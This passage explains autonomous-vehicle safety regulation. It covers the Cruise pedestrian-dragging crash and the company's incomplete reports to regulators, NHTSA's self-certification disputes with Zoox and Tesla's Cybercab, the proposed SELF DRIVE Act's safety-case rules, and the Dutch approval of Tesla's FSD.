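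| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | On the road | In the car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking | It is tracking both, and predicts that neither will enter its lane |
| −1.2 | She comes off the Nissan | Its tracking of her has become intermittent |
| −0.8 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane | It has not started to brake |
| −0.3 | She is lying in front of the car | It classifies her correctly for the last time, then detects only "occupied space" and brakes |
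| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel runs over her | It records a side collision |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off | It is trying to pull over |
| 5.8 | The car is dragging her, having reached up to 7.7 mph | It detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

The system used a deep-learning model to predict other road users' movements. Its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked only whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit the woman and throw her sideways.

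The dragging had a different cause, which was that the collision system misjudged where the car had hit the woman. After an impact, the system selected a manoeuvre according to what the car had hit and where, based on the tracked object's position just before contact. The woman was mostly hidden from the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers. They detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the system placed her at the side of the car. The car therefore pulled over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

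The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place and drove on. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car stopped because its rear wheel was turning at the wrong speed, which the software treated as a malfunction.

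Exponent found that the lapses in classifying the woman did not contribute to the dragging, because the collision system treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a person. The system had the wrong location, and a map error made the consequences worse. A test of the pedestrian detector alone, like the one for SMIRK, could have missed both faults.

When it announced the reviews, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded less firmly that the first impact "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so software that braked in response to a collision in the next lane would have had about two seconds to react. Exponent also concluded that an attentive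 driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on, as the Cruise car did when it dragged her.

### What Cruise said, and to whom

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved after the impact. By the first briefing, more than 100 employees had been in meetings or channels where people discussed the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging, and Cruise planned to play it for regulators without comment and wait for questions.

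| Audience | What Cruise provided | The dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, 2–3 October | A 21-second video that ended around the moment of impact | Left out |
| Mayor's office, 3 October | The full video, over a poor connection | Not mentioned |
| NHTSA, 3 October | The full video, which cut out before the car moved again; a copy that afternoon | Visible only in the copy |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 3 October | The full video, according to most Cruise staff; footage ending at the first stop, according to the DMV | Not mentioned |
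| City transport, police and fire officials, 3 October | The full video, several times, without faults | Officials noticed it, and Cruise confirmed it |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), 3 and 19 October | A phone call, then written answers and the full video | Visible only in the video |

Cruise also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car did stop, but for less than a tenth of a second. Staff wrote the line before they knew about the dragging, but kept using it into the afternoon of 3 October. That morning, senior leaders had discussed correcting the statement and decided against it. They were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. The public first learned of the dragging on 6 October, from a *Forbes* article that quoted a city politician.

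Before its briefing, NHTSA had asked in writing how the car behaved "following impact". According to notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it at the briefing. During the briefing, someone remarked that driving on with a person trapped under the car would be the worst possible response. The comment was probably about the rescue, but no one from Cruise pointed out that the car had done that.

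The written reports were worse, because no connection problem could explain the omission. NHTSA requires an account of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the first report to a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who received his draft did not add it. Cruise stated in the ten-day report that there were no updates. It included the dragging only in the 30-day report, after GM pressed it to.

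What the DMV saw on 3 October remains disputed. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. When Cruise showed a different recording on 13 October, a DMV official reportedly asked for the nine-camera view they had seen before. This suggests that the full video was on the screen on 3 October, but it does not show that the video played to the end. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute "beside the point" because Cruise should have described the dragging in words.

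### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's omission. Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled software in 950 vehicles because the cars could pull over after a collision when they should stay put. Fortune (2023) reported that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned in November. In December the company cut 24% of its staff.

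Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case, which could have led to a fine of $1.5 million. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the settlement. Cruise admitted the charge, paid $500,000 and agreed to three years of cooperation and annual compliance reports. Prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks the agreement. The next month GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing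 competition, and would turn to driver assistance for private cars.

### Two reviews for the company under review

Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the DMV suspended Cruise, and Cruise also hired Exponent. Cruise accurately called the results "third-party findings", but both firms were working for a client under investigation.

The two firms had far better access than an unpaid outsider could expect. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Exponent inspected the car, went through its recordings frame by frame and questioned the engineers. Both firms evidently examined the evidence, unlike QinetiQ in the Nimrod case.

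The investigation still had important gaps. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, so its account of the disputed meetings comes mainly from Cruise's side. It learned only after the December job cuts about two remote-assistance workers who had watched the crash. One had told a colleague that you could "see and hear the bumps". Of the two, one declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) notes that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, could not guarantee that the data were complete, and did not have time to evaluate all the relevant software.

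Neither firm assessed whether Cruise's cars and safety processes were good enough. Quinn Emanuel left that question to engineers, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology from its review. Readers therefore know why the car dragged the woman, but not whether anyone at Cruise had considered the hazard before release, or how the map error went undetected.

Cruise released the Quinn Emanuel report to the public and waived some of its legal privilege, which prosecutors later counted in its favour. Publication was not entirely voluntary, because a CPUC judge had already ordered Cruise to file the report. The public version of Exponent's analysis is much less complete. To protect business secrets, Cruise had most of the description of the perception system blacked out, along with much of the analysis of how the software interpreted the collision. Other engineers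 cannot fully check the conclusions from this version.

Quinn Emanuel's criticism of its client is credible because it was against the client's interest. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Its finding on intent deserves more caution. The firm concluded that the evidence to date did not establish that employees meant to mislead regulators, partly because they were unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video while hiding it from the DMV. Ten months later, Cruise admitted a charge that included intent to influence an investigation. The prosecutors' published account of events closely matches Quinn Emanuel's, so the prosecutors and the firm differ mainly in what they inferred. A company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial. But the firm's published review contains second-hand reports that staff felt they had "dodged a bullet" when the DMV did not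 notice the dragging.

Luu, who wrote a detailed summary of the report, thinks Cruise behaved normally for a technology company and was probably more open than most large firms. If so, regulators should expect similar omissions from other companies.

### Wrong evidence and withheld evidence

The problem with Cruise's 21-second video was where it ended. The footage was genuine, and an expert who examined every frame would have found nothing false in it. The Nimrod's safety case, by contrast, described a fire-extinguishing system that did not exist, an error that anyone who inspected the bay could have found.

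Checks catch wrong evidence by comparing a claim with what actually happened. The Michigan hospital recalculated Epic's accuracy from its own records, and Exponent compared the car's record of a side impact with the camera footage. Such checks can miss withheld evidence because there may be no false claim to test.

Finding evidence that a company has withheld requires either a source the company does not control or a right to the complete record. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, and *Forbes* learned of it from the politician. NHTSA discovered it by watching the copy of the video it had requested.

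A precise request also makes gaps easier to see. On 10 October the DMV asked for nine camera views, from a minute before the impact until police told Cruise's remote operator to disable the car's self-driving system. Cruise showed the DMV only six, leaving out those from the low front cameras, which captured the impact best. DMV officials noticed immediately that some views were missing.

If a reporting rule requires a detail, omitting it can make the report a false statement. NHTSA's form required post-crash details, which allowed prosecutors to treat a report without them as a false record. Cruise had no comparable legal form to fill in when it spoke to journalists. The rule did not reveal the omission by itself, because the report would have looked complete to someone who read nothing else. Crash statistics would not have revealed it either, because they count one injury crash whether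 the car stops or drags the person down the street.

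## Self-certification in the United States: the Tesla Cybercab, Zoox and the SELF DRIVE Act

NHTSA could fine Cruise for an incomplete crash report, but it had never approved Cruise's driving software, because under self-certification manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The law, quoted in NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), forbids a company to issue this certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has "reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect".

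### What the certificate covers

Most of the standards concern equipment. The driver must have a foot control for the brakes, mirrors of a specified kind, a display showing the gear, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. No federal standard now in force tests how well the software drives, for instance whether it obeys a police officer or keeps out of a closed lane. The closest is a standard for automatic emergency braking that NHTSA issued in 2024, which includes track tests of whether a car brakes for pedestrians, but manufacturers don't have to comply until September 2029. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* described performance standards for automated vehicles as "first-ever" and still under development.

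Part of the difficulty is legal, because federal safety standards must be objective. In practice, this means that two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result. A maximum stopping distance from 60 mph meets that condition. A requirement that a car "drives safely through a school zone" would meet it only if the standard also specified the layout of the zone, the movements of the children and the pass mark, and a developer could then train its software to pass that exact test.

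Waymo's Jaguars still have steering wheels, pedals and mirrors, so they can meet the equipment standards without any federal review of the software. A vehicle with no pedals raises the legal question of whether it meets those standards, however well it drives.

### Zoox asks for an exemption

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no manual controls. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Zoox at first certified the vehicle itself, in 2022, instead of relying on an exemption, and that NHTSA then opened an investigation, leading to a standoff of about two years. In a letter to the agency, Zoox said it had acted "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, and acknowledged NHTSA's position that they require hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors.

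In August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles on public roads, on condition that it remove or cover its statements that they complied with federal safety standards. Zoox needed a second exemption to charge passengers. NHTSA (2026) published that application in March, took public comments until 10 April and committed to publishing the reasons for its decision.

NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox an exemption that runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, lights, rear visibility and brakes. The legal ground is that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA therefore had to judge the safety of the whole vehicle, not only the missing wipers. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*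 (2026) describes the exemption as approval for limited commercial deployment.

The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and only under "Operational Authorizations", which NHTSA can widen as the driving system matures. Carscoops' *Amazon's Zoox Can Now Charge For Rides* (2026) lists further conditions, including extra reporting, a public map and remote operators based in the United States. NHTSA can also revoke the exemption.

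Because Zoox left out the pedals, NHTSA has leverage over its software that it lacks over Waymo's, where it must generally wait for signs of a defect. The public file includes the owner's manual, a guide for emergency crews and a version of Zoox's answers to NHTSA's questions, although some appendices are confidential.

### Tesla certifies the Cybercab itself

Tesla now relies on a reading of the standards much like the one Zoox gave up. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and told NHTSA that the vehicles met every applicable standard. The agency opened an "audit query" the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000.

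A week later NHTSA sent the Special Order, with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules for human drivers were never "applicable" to a car that does all the driving. In Request 10, NHTSA asks Tesla to list every standard, or part of one, that it considers inapplicable, and to state whether its certificate depends on that view.

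The brake standard shows why it is hard to decide whether a car without a pedal complies. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes its wording: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." A car without a pedal fails this requirement if it is read literally, but the requirement makes little sense for a car in which nobody's foot should be on the brake. Neither Zoox's reading of the standards nor Tesla's is absurd, but NHTSA rejected Zoox's.

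Several of NHTSA's questions concern another possible defence. The agency asks whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car. If it did, Tesla would have to explain how it could then remove them, because the law also forbids manufacturers from making required safety equipment inoperative. The questions are not evidence that Tesla did any of this.

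Request 9 would be useful in almost any safety review. It asks for all information suggesting that the Cybercab does not comply, including results from tests that Tesla classed as failures or considered invalid. Cruise's regulators had to discover what the company left out, but to hide such evidence here, Tesla would have to withhold it when answering a direct question under oath, which can be a crime.

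The financial penalty accumulates at up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million, so a single continuing violation would take nearly 14 years to reach the maximum. The criminal penalty for falsifying or withholding information, up to 15 years in prison, is probably a stronger deterrent.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. Tesla answered, but the public version of its response reads only "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Rivers reported this on 6 November, and NHTSA had not announced a finding by then. The agency can read the full answer, but outside engineers and lawyers cannot. Some of the file may well contain trade secrets, but a list of the federal standards that Tesla thinks apply to its car seems unlikely to be one.

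*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) rightly points out that self-certification is the normal procedure, not a shortcut Tesla invented. Tesla also has a clear commercial motive. According to Axios, chief executive Elon Musk's strategy depends on producing Cybercabs by the millions, and at 2,500 a year the first million would take 400 years.

### The rules may change before the inquiry ends

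NHTSA is rewriting the standards at issue. When it announced the Cybercab inquiry, it said that it had eight rulemakings under way, including changes to the rules on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and that the existing standards remain in force until those are finished. It has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive. According to Axios, Tesla is betting that its reading of the standards will survive scrutiny or that the rules will change before the disagreement matters.

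In July 2026 NHTSA announced an interim rule that lets the agency apply an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption was granted. If Tesla lost the argument, it could ask for such an exemption for the Cybercabs it has already made, though it would then be subject to the cap.

Removing pointless pedal rules is sensible, but it could leave a gap if it happens before NHTSA has standards for driving performance. The agency expects that exemptions like Zoox's may become unnecessary once it has updated the equipment standards. Its main effort to develop driving standards is a $5 million research consortium that will run for three years, until about mid-2029. If the equipment rules change first, a company could certify a robotaxi without pedals and avoid an exemption review, and the only federal test of the vehicle's driving would be for emergency braking.

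NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. Unlike a standard, the guidance does not bind manufacturers. Its topics include remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and safety management systems (an organisation's procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risks over a product's life). The case in which a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian is a good reason to cover behaviour after a crash.

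### What companies must report after a crash

NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, so it depends heavily on learning about failures afterwards. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian. Operators of automated driving systems must also report less serious crashes monthly.

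The order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, a gap that two senators raised in their letter about Tesla. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and Tesla publishes totals that it defines and presents as it chooses.

The reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit query after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of these reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. Whatever the cause, anyone who analysed the data before the late reports arrived had an incomplete count.

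A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. Outside engineers would want these parts most. They could use the version to tell whether an update had made the car worse, and the written account might be the only place they could learn that a car had kept driving with someone underneath it.

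### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 5 February 2026. As introduced, the bill would forbid a manufacturer to sell an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless the manufacturer had developed a safety case. The requirement would cover the Cybercab and Waymo's cars, but not driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

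The bill defines a safety case as a set of claims, with arguments and evidence behind them, for the manufacturer's own conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The document must describe:

- the hardware and software, including sensors and backup systems
- the operational design domain and how the system drives within it
- the engineering methods, including each hazard analysis
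- the system's safety performance, with the acceptance criteria that the manufacturer used
- how the system anticipates and responds to a possible crash
- any warning that the car gives nearby road users when it stops because it cannot continue

It must also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. The car must recognise the limits of its operational design domain, respond properly to pedestrians and cyclists, obey traffic laws, and deal with school buses and emergency vehicles. The list is well chosen, since Waymo's recent trouble has involved several of these abilities. (The bill's cross-reference is wrong. It places the competencies in a paragraph that actually concerns a report to Congress, though a later draft could easily correct this.)

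The definition's omissions matter more. The manufacturer picks its own acceptance criteria, and the bill sets neither a maximum crash rate nor a human baseline. It does not mention training data or verification data, although most of the argument about a learned component concerns them. It also does not require evidence against the conclusion, so it is open to Nancy Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. Unlike UL 4600, the bill does not require an independent assessor.

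The bill would require NHTSA to issue a standard by 30 September 2027 requiring a safety case for each version of a driving system. This matters for learned components because they change with every retraining. But the bill does not define "version", so a company that updates its software every few weeks could dispute how often it must revise its safety case.

### Who would read the safety case, and what if it was poor?

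The manufacturer would have to give NHTSA the safety case only if the agency asked for it, and no clause gives the public or a state the right to read it. Nobody would have to approve the safety case, but NHTSA could write procedures for manufacturers to certify that they had completed one. That would extend self-certification from the brakes to the argument that the software is safe.

NHTSA could seek civil penalties from a manufacturer with no safety case, or with one that lacked a required part. A complete but badly reasoned safety case would be harder to deal with. For example, a manufacturer could include the required hazard analysis, mention stopped school buses in it, and rate the danger as tolerable, as the Nimrod team did with the fire hazard. NHTSA could argue that the evidence does not support that conclusion, but the bill does not specify how strong the support must be.

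NHTSA could still order a recall for an unreasonable safety risk, and injured people could still sue, because the bill preserves liability under common law. Both remedies are most likely to matter after something has gone wrong on the road. NHTSA could improve matters by writing "objective content requirements" for safety cases, which the bill allows but does not require. For instance, it could require the size and origin of the verification data and a list of known failures.

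The SELF DRIVE Act would also settle most of the Cybercab dispute. Federal standards could no longer require controls meant only for a human driver in a vehicle that always drives itself, as long as a passenger could order the vehicle to stop safely and then get out.

### Mileage at last, but fewer crash details

The bill would replace the crash-reporting order for automated driving systems with a national database.

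| | Current order | SELF DRIVE Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Automated driving systems and driver assistance | Automated driving systems; the order would remain for driver assistance |
| Deadline for serious crashes | Five days after the company learns of the crash | 30 days after the crash or 10 days after the company learns of it, whichever is later |
| Minor injuries | Included for automated driving systems | Left out unless someone goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs a tow, or the crash involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user |
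| Miles driven | Not required | A total every quarter, for five years |

The mileage reports would be an improvement because outsiders could, for the first time, calculate a crash rate for every operator without relying on figures it chose to publish. But the bill requires only total mileage, with no breakdown by city, type of road or software version. By Waymo's baselines, human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. A robotaxi company that drove like the local people could therefore look three times safer in Phoenix than in San Francisco.

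The narrower definition of a crash would also prevent anyone from using the federal database to reproduce Waymo's count of all injury crashes. NHTSA's form required Cruise to give details from before, during and after the crash, whereas the bill would require "a summary of the circumstances". Prosecutors might find it harder to show that leaving out what the car did after the crash made such a summary false.

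### Flexibility or self-assessment

The supporters' best argument for safety cases is that automated driving systems differ too much for one fixed test. SMIRK needed limits on missed pedestrians, while a single model like SimLingo needs evidence about whole drives. A safety case lets each developer present the evidence that suits its design. NHTSA can also write a safety case requirement sooner than it can write an objective standard for good driving.

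Supporters also want to avoid delay. Zoox spent about two years in a dispute over controls that no passenger would use. If other robotaxis turn out to crash as rarely as Waymo's, slow approval will lead to deaths that faster approval would have prevented. This argument is much weaker for a company without a comparable safety record, but the bill treats companies the same whether or not they have one.

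The third argument is for a single national rule. NHTSA complains of a "patchwork" of state regulation, and a company that operates in 15 cities has good reason to want one set of requirements. But a national rule replaces state checks, so it should be at least as good at finding faults.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, is among the bill's critics. The bill's most serious problem is that it combines a private, unreviewed safety case with limits on the states. A state could not prohibit the sale or introduction of a system whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, or require its own reports of the crashes that the bill covers. Without those limits, the bill would mostly add to current law, which does not require a safety case.

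### From a one-vote margin to a bill for trucks

A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, but by 17 June the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on it, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee had approved a separate vehicle-safety bill with no major provisions on automated vehicles. Its leaders still hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to a large transport package.

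Part of the idea has advanced further in a bill about trucks and buses, the BUILD America 250 Act, which the House transport committee approved by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to set a standard requiring manufacturers of automated commercial vehicles to show, through a documented safety case, that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver.

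That is a clearer target than "unreasonable risk", because a reviewer can ask for crash rates and compare them. The result would still depend on which human drivers the department chose as the baseline. For fatal crashes, a new truck fleet would need hundreds of millions of miles before its record could show whether it met the target. Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from tests and simulation.

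The package was awaiting a full House vote in mid-June, and the Senate's commerce committee was reportedly preparing its own legislation for cars and trucks. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The SELF DRIVE Act's first deadline was 30 September 2026, for the rule creating the crash database, and it has passed.

### California's permits

California already checks companies before they operate. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test driverless cars on public roads and another to deploy them. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. In April 2025 the department proposed making a safety case part of the application for a driverless permit. The department would then have the safety case when deciding on the permit, instead of having to ask for it later.

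The permits also let the state act quickly. The department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash in San Francisco, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in which nobody was injured. Neither step required proof that the vehicle violated a federal standard.

It is unclear how much of this power would survive the SELF DRIVE Act. The bill lets states keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration and insurance rules, and a ban on driving on freeways looks more like a traffic rule than a ban on sales. But a company like Waymo, which sells rides rather than cars, could argue that refusing it a permit amounts to prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the introduction of its vehicles. The courts would probably have to decide.

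## Type approval: the Dutch approval of Tesla's system and the UN rules for driverless vehicles

Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle or system before its maker can sell it. On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, became the first in Europe to approve FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance system that Tesla sells in the United States without advance approval. RDW had test tracks, access to Tesla's data and the power to refuse approval. It has published almost none of its results, so outsiders know more about Tesla and RDW's negotiations over the review than about its findings.

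### An exemption for new technology

Driver assistance in Europe normally falls under UN Regulation No. 171. Its annexes, published on EUR-Lex, cover an audit of the system's design, physical tests and the credibility of simulations. FSD does some things that this regulation does not yet allow, so Tesla also needed exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. The procedure has four steps:

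1. The maker applies to one national authority, which can issue a provisional approval for its own country.
2. Other EU countries can recognise that approval on their own roads.
3. The authority asks the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU, and the member states vote in a committee. A majority must be in favour.
4. If they agree, the Commission must start adapting the ordinary rules, in this case by proposing changes to Regulation No. 171.

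The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objects to how the last two steps combine. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a vote on one company's product becomes a decision about assisted driving in general, yet the committee meets in private and outside groups have no formal way to comment.

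Ford obtained approval under Article 39 before Tesla did, for its BlueCruise system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla's system also works in cities and on rural roads, where there are pedestrians, cyclists and junctions.

RDW's main restriction is that drivers must be able to take over at once. According to its April statement, they may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check whether their eyes are on the road. A driver who ignores repeated warnings temporarily loses the use of the system. RDW also requires Tesla to report on the system's safety every month instead of every year.

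The approval initially let the system exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which allowed 75 km/h in a 50 km/h street. In November 2026 RDW approved a cut to 10%, or 55 km/h in that street, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Tesla had requested the change. The new cap only helps if the car identifies the limit correctly, and a Belgian safety group found in September that the system often misreads speed limits. If it reads a 50 km/h limit as 70 km/h, the car could still drive at 77 km/h.

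### Eighteen months of tests

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June after questions in parliament, lists more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven by test vehicles with FSD in Europe. It compared these with data from recent Teslas without FSD, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. Electrek (2026) adds that the programme included more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers and 4,500 track scenarios, and that Tesla submitted documents on over 400 requirements.

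This is far more than QinetiQ did for the Nimrod, but these figures measure only the amount of work. RDW has not published which scenarios the car failed, how often test drivers had to intervene, or what level of performance it would have rejected.

RDW also weakened its conclusion, from writing in April that the system "is safer than other driver assistance systems" to writing in June that it is "at least as safe as" the others. Both times it cited the system's strict monitoring of the driver. Neither version compares FSD with a person driving without such a system, the comparison that matters most to other road users. In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC writes that independent research has found no evidence that this kind of assisted driving adds any safety benefit to the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires.

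Even if the car had passed all 1,000 test runs, and the runs were independent and representative, its true failure rate could be as high as one in 333. The road data cover only 1.8 million kilometres, or 1.1 million miles. By Tesla's American figures, its manually driven cars have one major collision per 2.2 million miles, so over the distance in the road data they would have about half a collision on average and a 60% chance of none. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence that FSD crashes less than manual driving.

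Tesla therefore used substitutes for crashes in its European research. A Reuters investigation of October 2026, carried in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), lists them as honking, infrequent use of indicators, hard cornering, rapid acceleration or braking, and automatic emergency braking. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the method for Reuters considered honking and indicator use poor signs of danger. Hard braking is a better sign, but its relation to crash rates is not well established. FSD signals automatically, so it could score better than human drivers on indicator use without being any less likely to crash.

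The researchers also objected that Tesla had compared its own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually. RDW says it compared test vehicles with FSD to recent Teslas without it, which suggests a similar design. RDW may have corrected for the difference between the drivers, but it has not explained how. It did not comment to Reuters on Tesla's European data.

Evidence from Dutch customers has grown much faster. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. At the rate Tesla reports for FSD in America, there would have been roughly three major collisions over that distance. Dutch roads may be safer, the drivers may have been lucky, or RDW may not count an ordinary airbag crash as "relevant", a term its statement does not define. On 1 December NodoZone's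 *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that RDW had recorded no incidents that required it to intervene, which is a different and possibly looser test. Neither statement is much evidence about deaths, because at the American rate, human drivers would have an 85% chance of covering 15 million miles without one.

### The figures Tesla showed to regulators

On 15 June 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had also given its disputed American safety figures to regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). According to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Says FSD Is Safer, But Its Numbers Tell A Messier Story*, Tesla told RDW in a letter of November 2024 that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads". Tesla later told Swedish officials that FSD drives more than seven times as far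 between crashes as the average American driver, and could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. The sevenfold figure compares airbag crashes in Teslas with a much broader set of crashes in other cars.

The Dutch government answered the next day. Habtamu de Hoop, a member of parliament, asked the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, to pause the approval and consult ETSC. *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Karremans accepted that the figures were open to question but told parliament that they "played no part in the RDW's positive assessment". He refused to pause the approval. He also refused to consult ETSC, because that would cast doubt on a system that RDW had tested independently, but said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament.

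RDW's answers are harder to reconcile. It told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". Two days later, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW had relied on data from Tesla as well as its own tests, and that it denied Tesla had supplied misleading data. RDW most likely set aside the American crash statistics and used Tesla's European test data.

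The minister's answer is credible because RDW had already stated in April that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. American crash rates would therefore have been of little use to RDW even if Tesla had calculated them properly. For the same reason, the American investigations into FSD do not show that the European version has the same faults. Still, outsiders cannot confirm what counted in the assessment without seeing the file. The minister's answer also covers only the American figures, so it doesn't address the criticisms of Tesla's European study.

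### Invoices, deadlines and confidential files

For its October investigation, Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) covers the main Dutch exchanges. In November 2024 a Tesla employee wrote that starting vehicle tests that month was "mission critical for our leadership" and that the leadership would "measure the goodwill" of RDW by whether it met the date.

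Under European rules, the carmaker pays for the review. In April 2025 RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months' work. Tesla called this "extremely high", refused to pay until it received an hour-by-hour account for each employee, and objected to paying for five RDW staff to visit its factory near Berlin. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might "adjust or reduce the required effort".

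Some of this is ordinary, since any customer may ask for an itemised bill. RDW told Reuters that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not compromise its independence. When Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely, which may be adequate for a simple braking test. Five experts on automated-vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and worried about RDW's impartiality because of the conciliatory tone. The published extracts do not show RDW dropping a test that its engineers thought necessary, which would be more damaging, but Reuters concluded that Tesla had some success in setting the terms and methods of the review.

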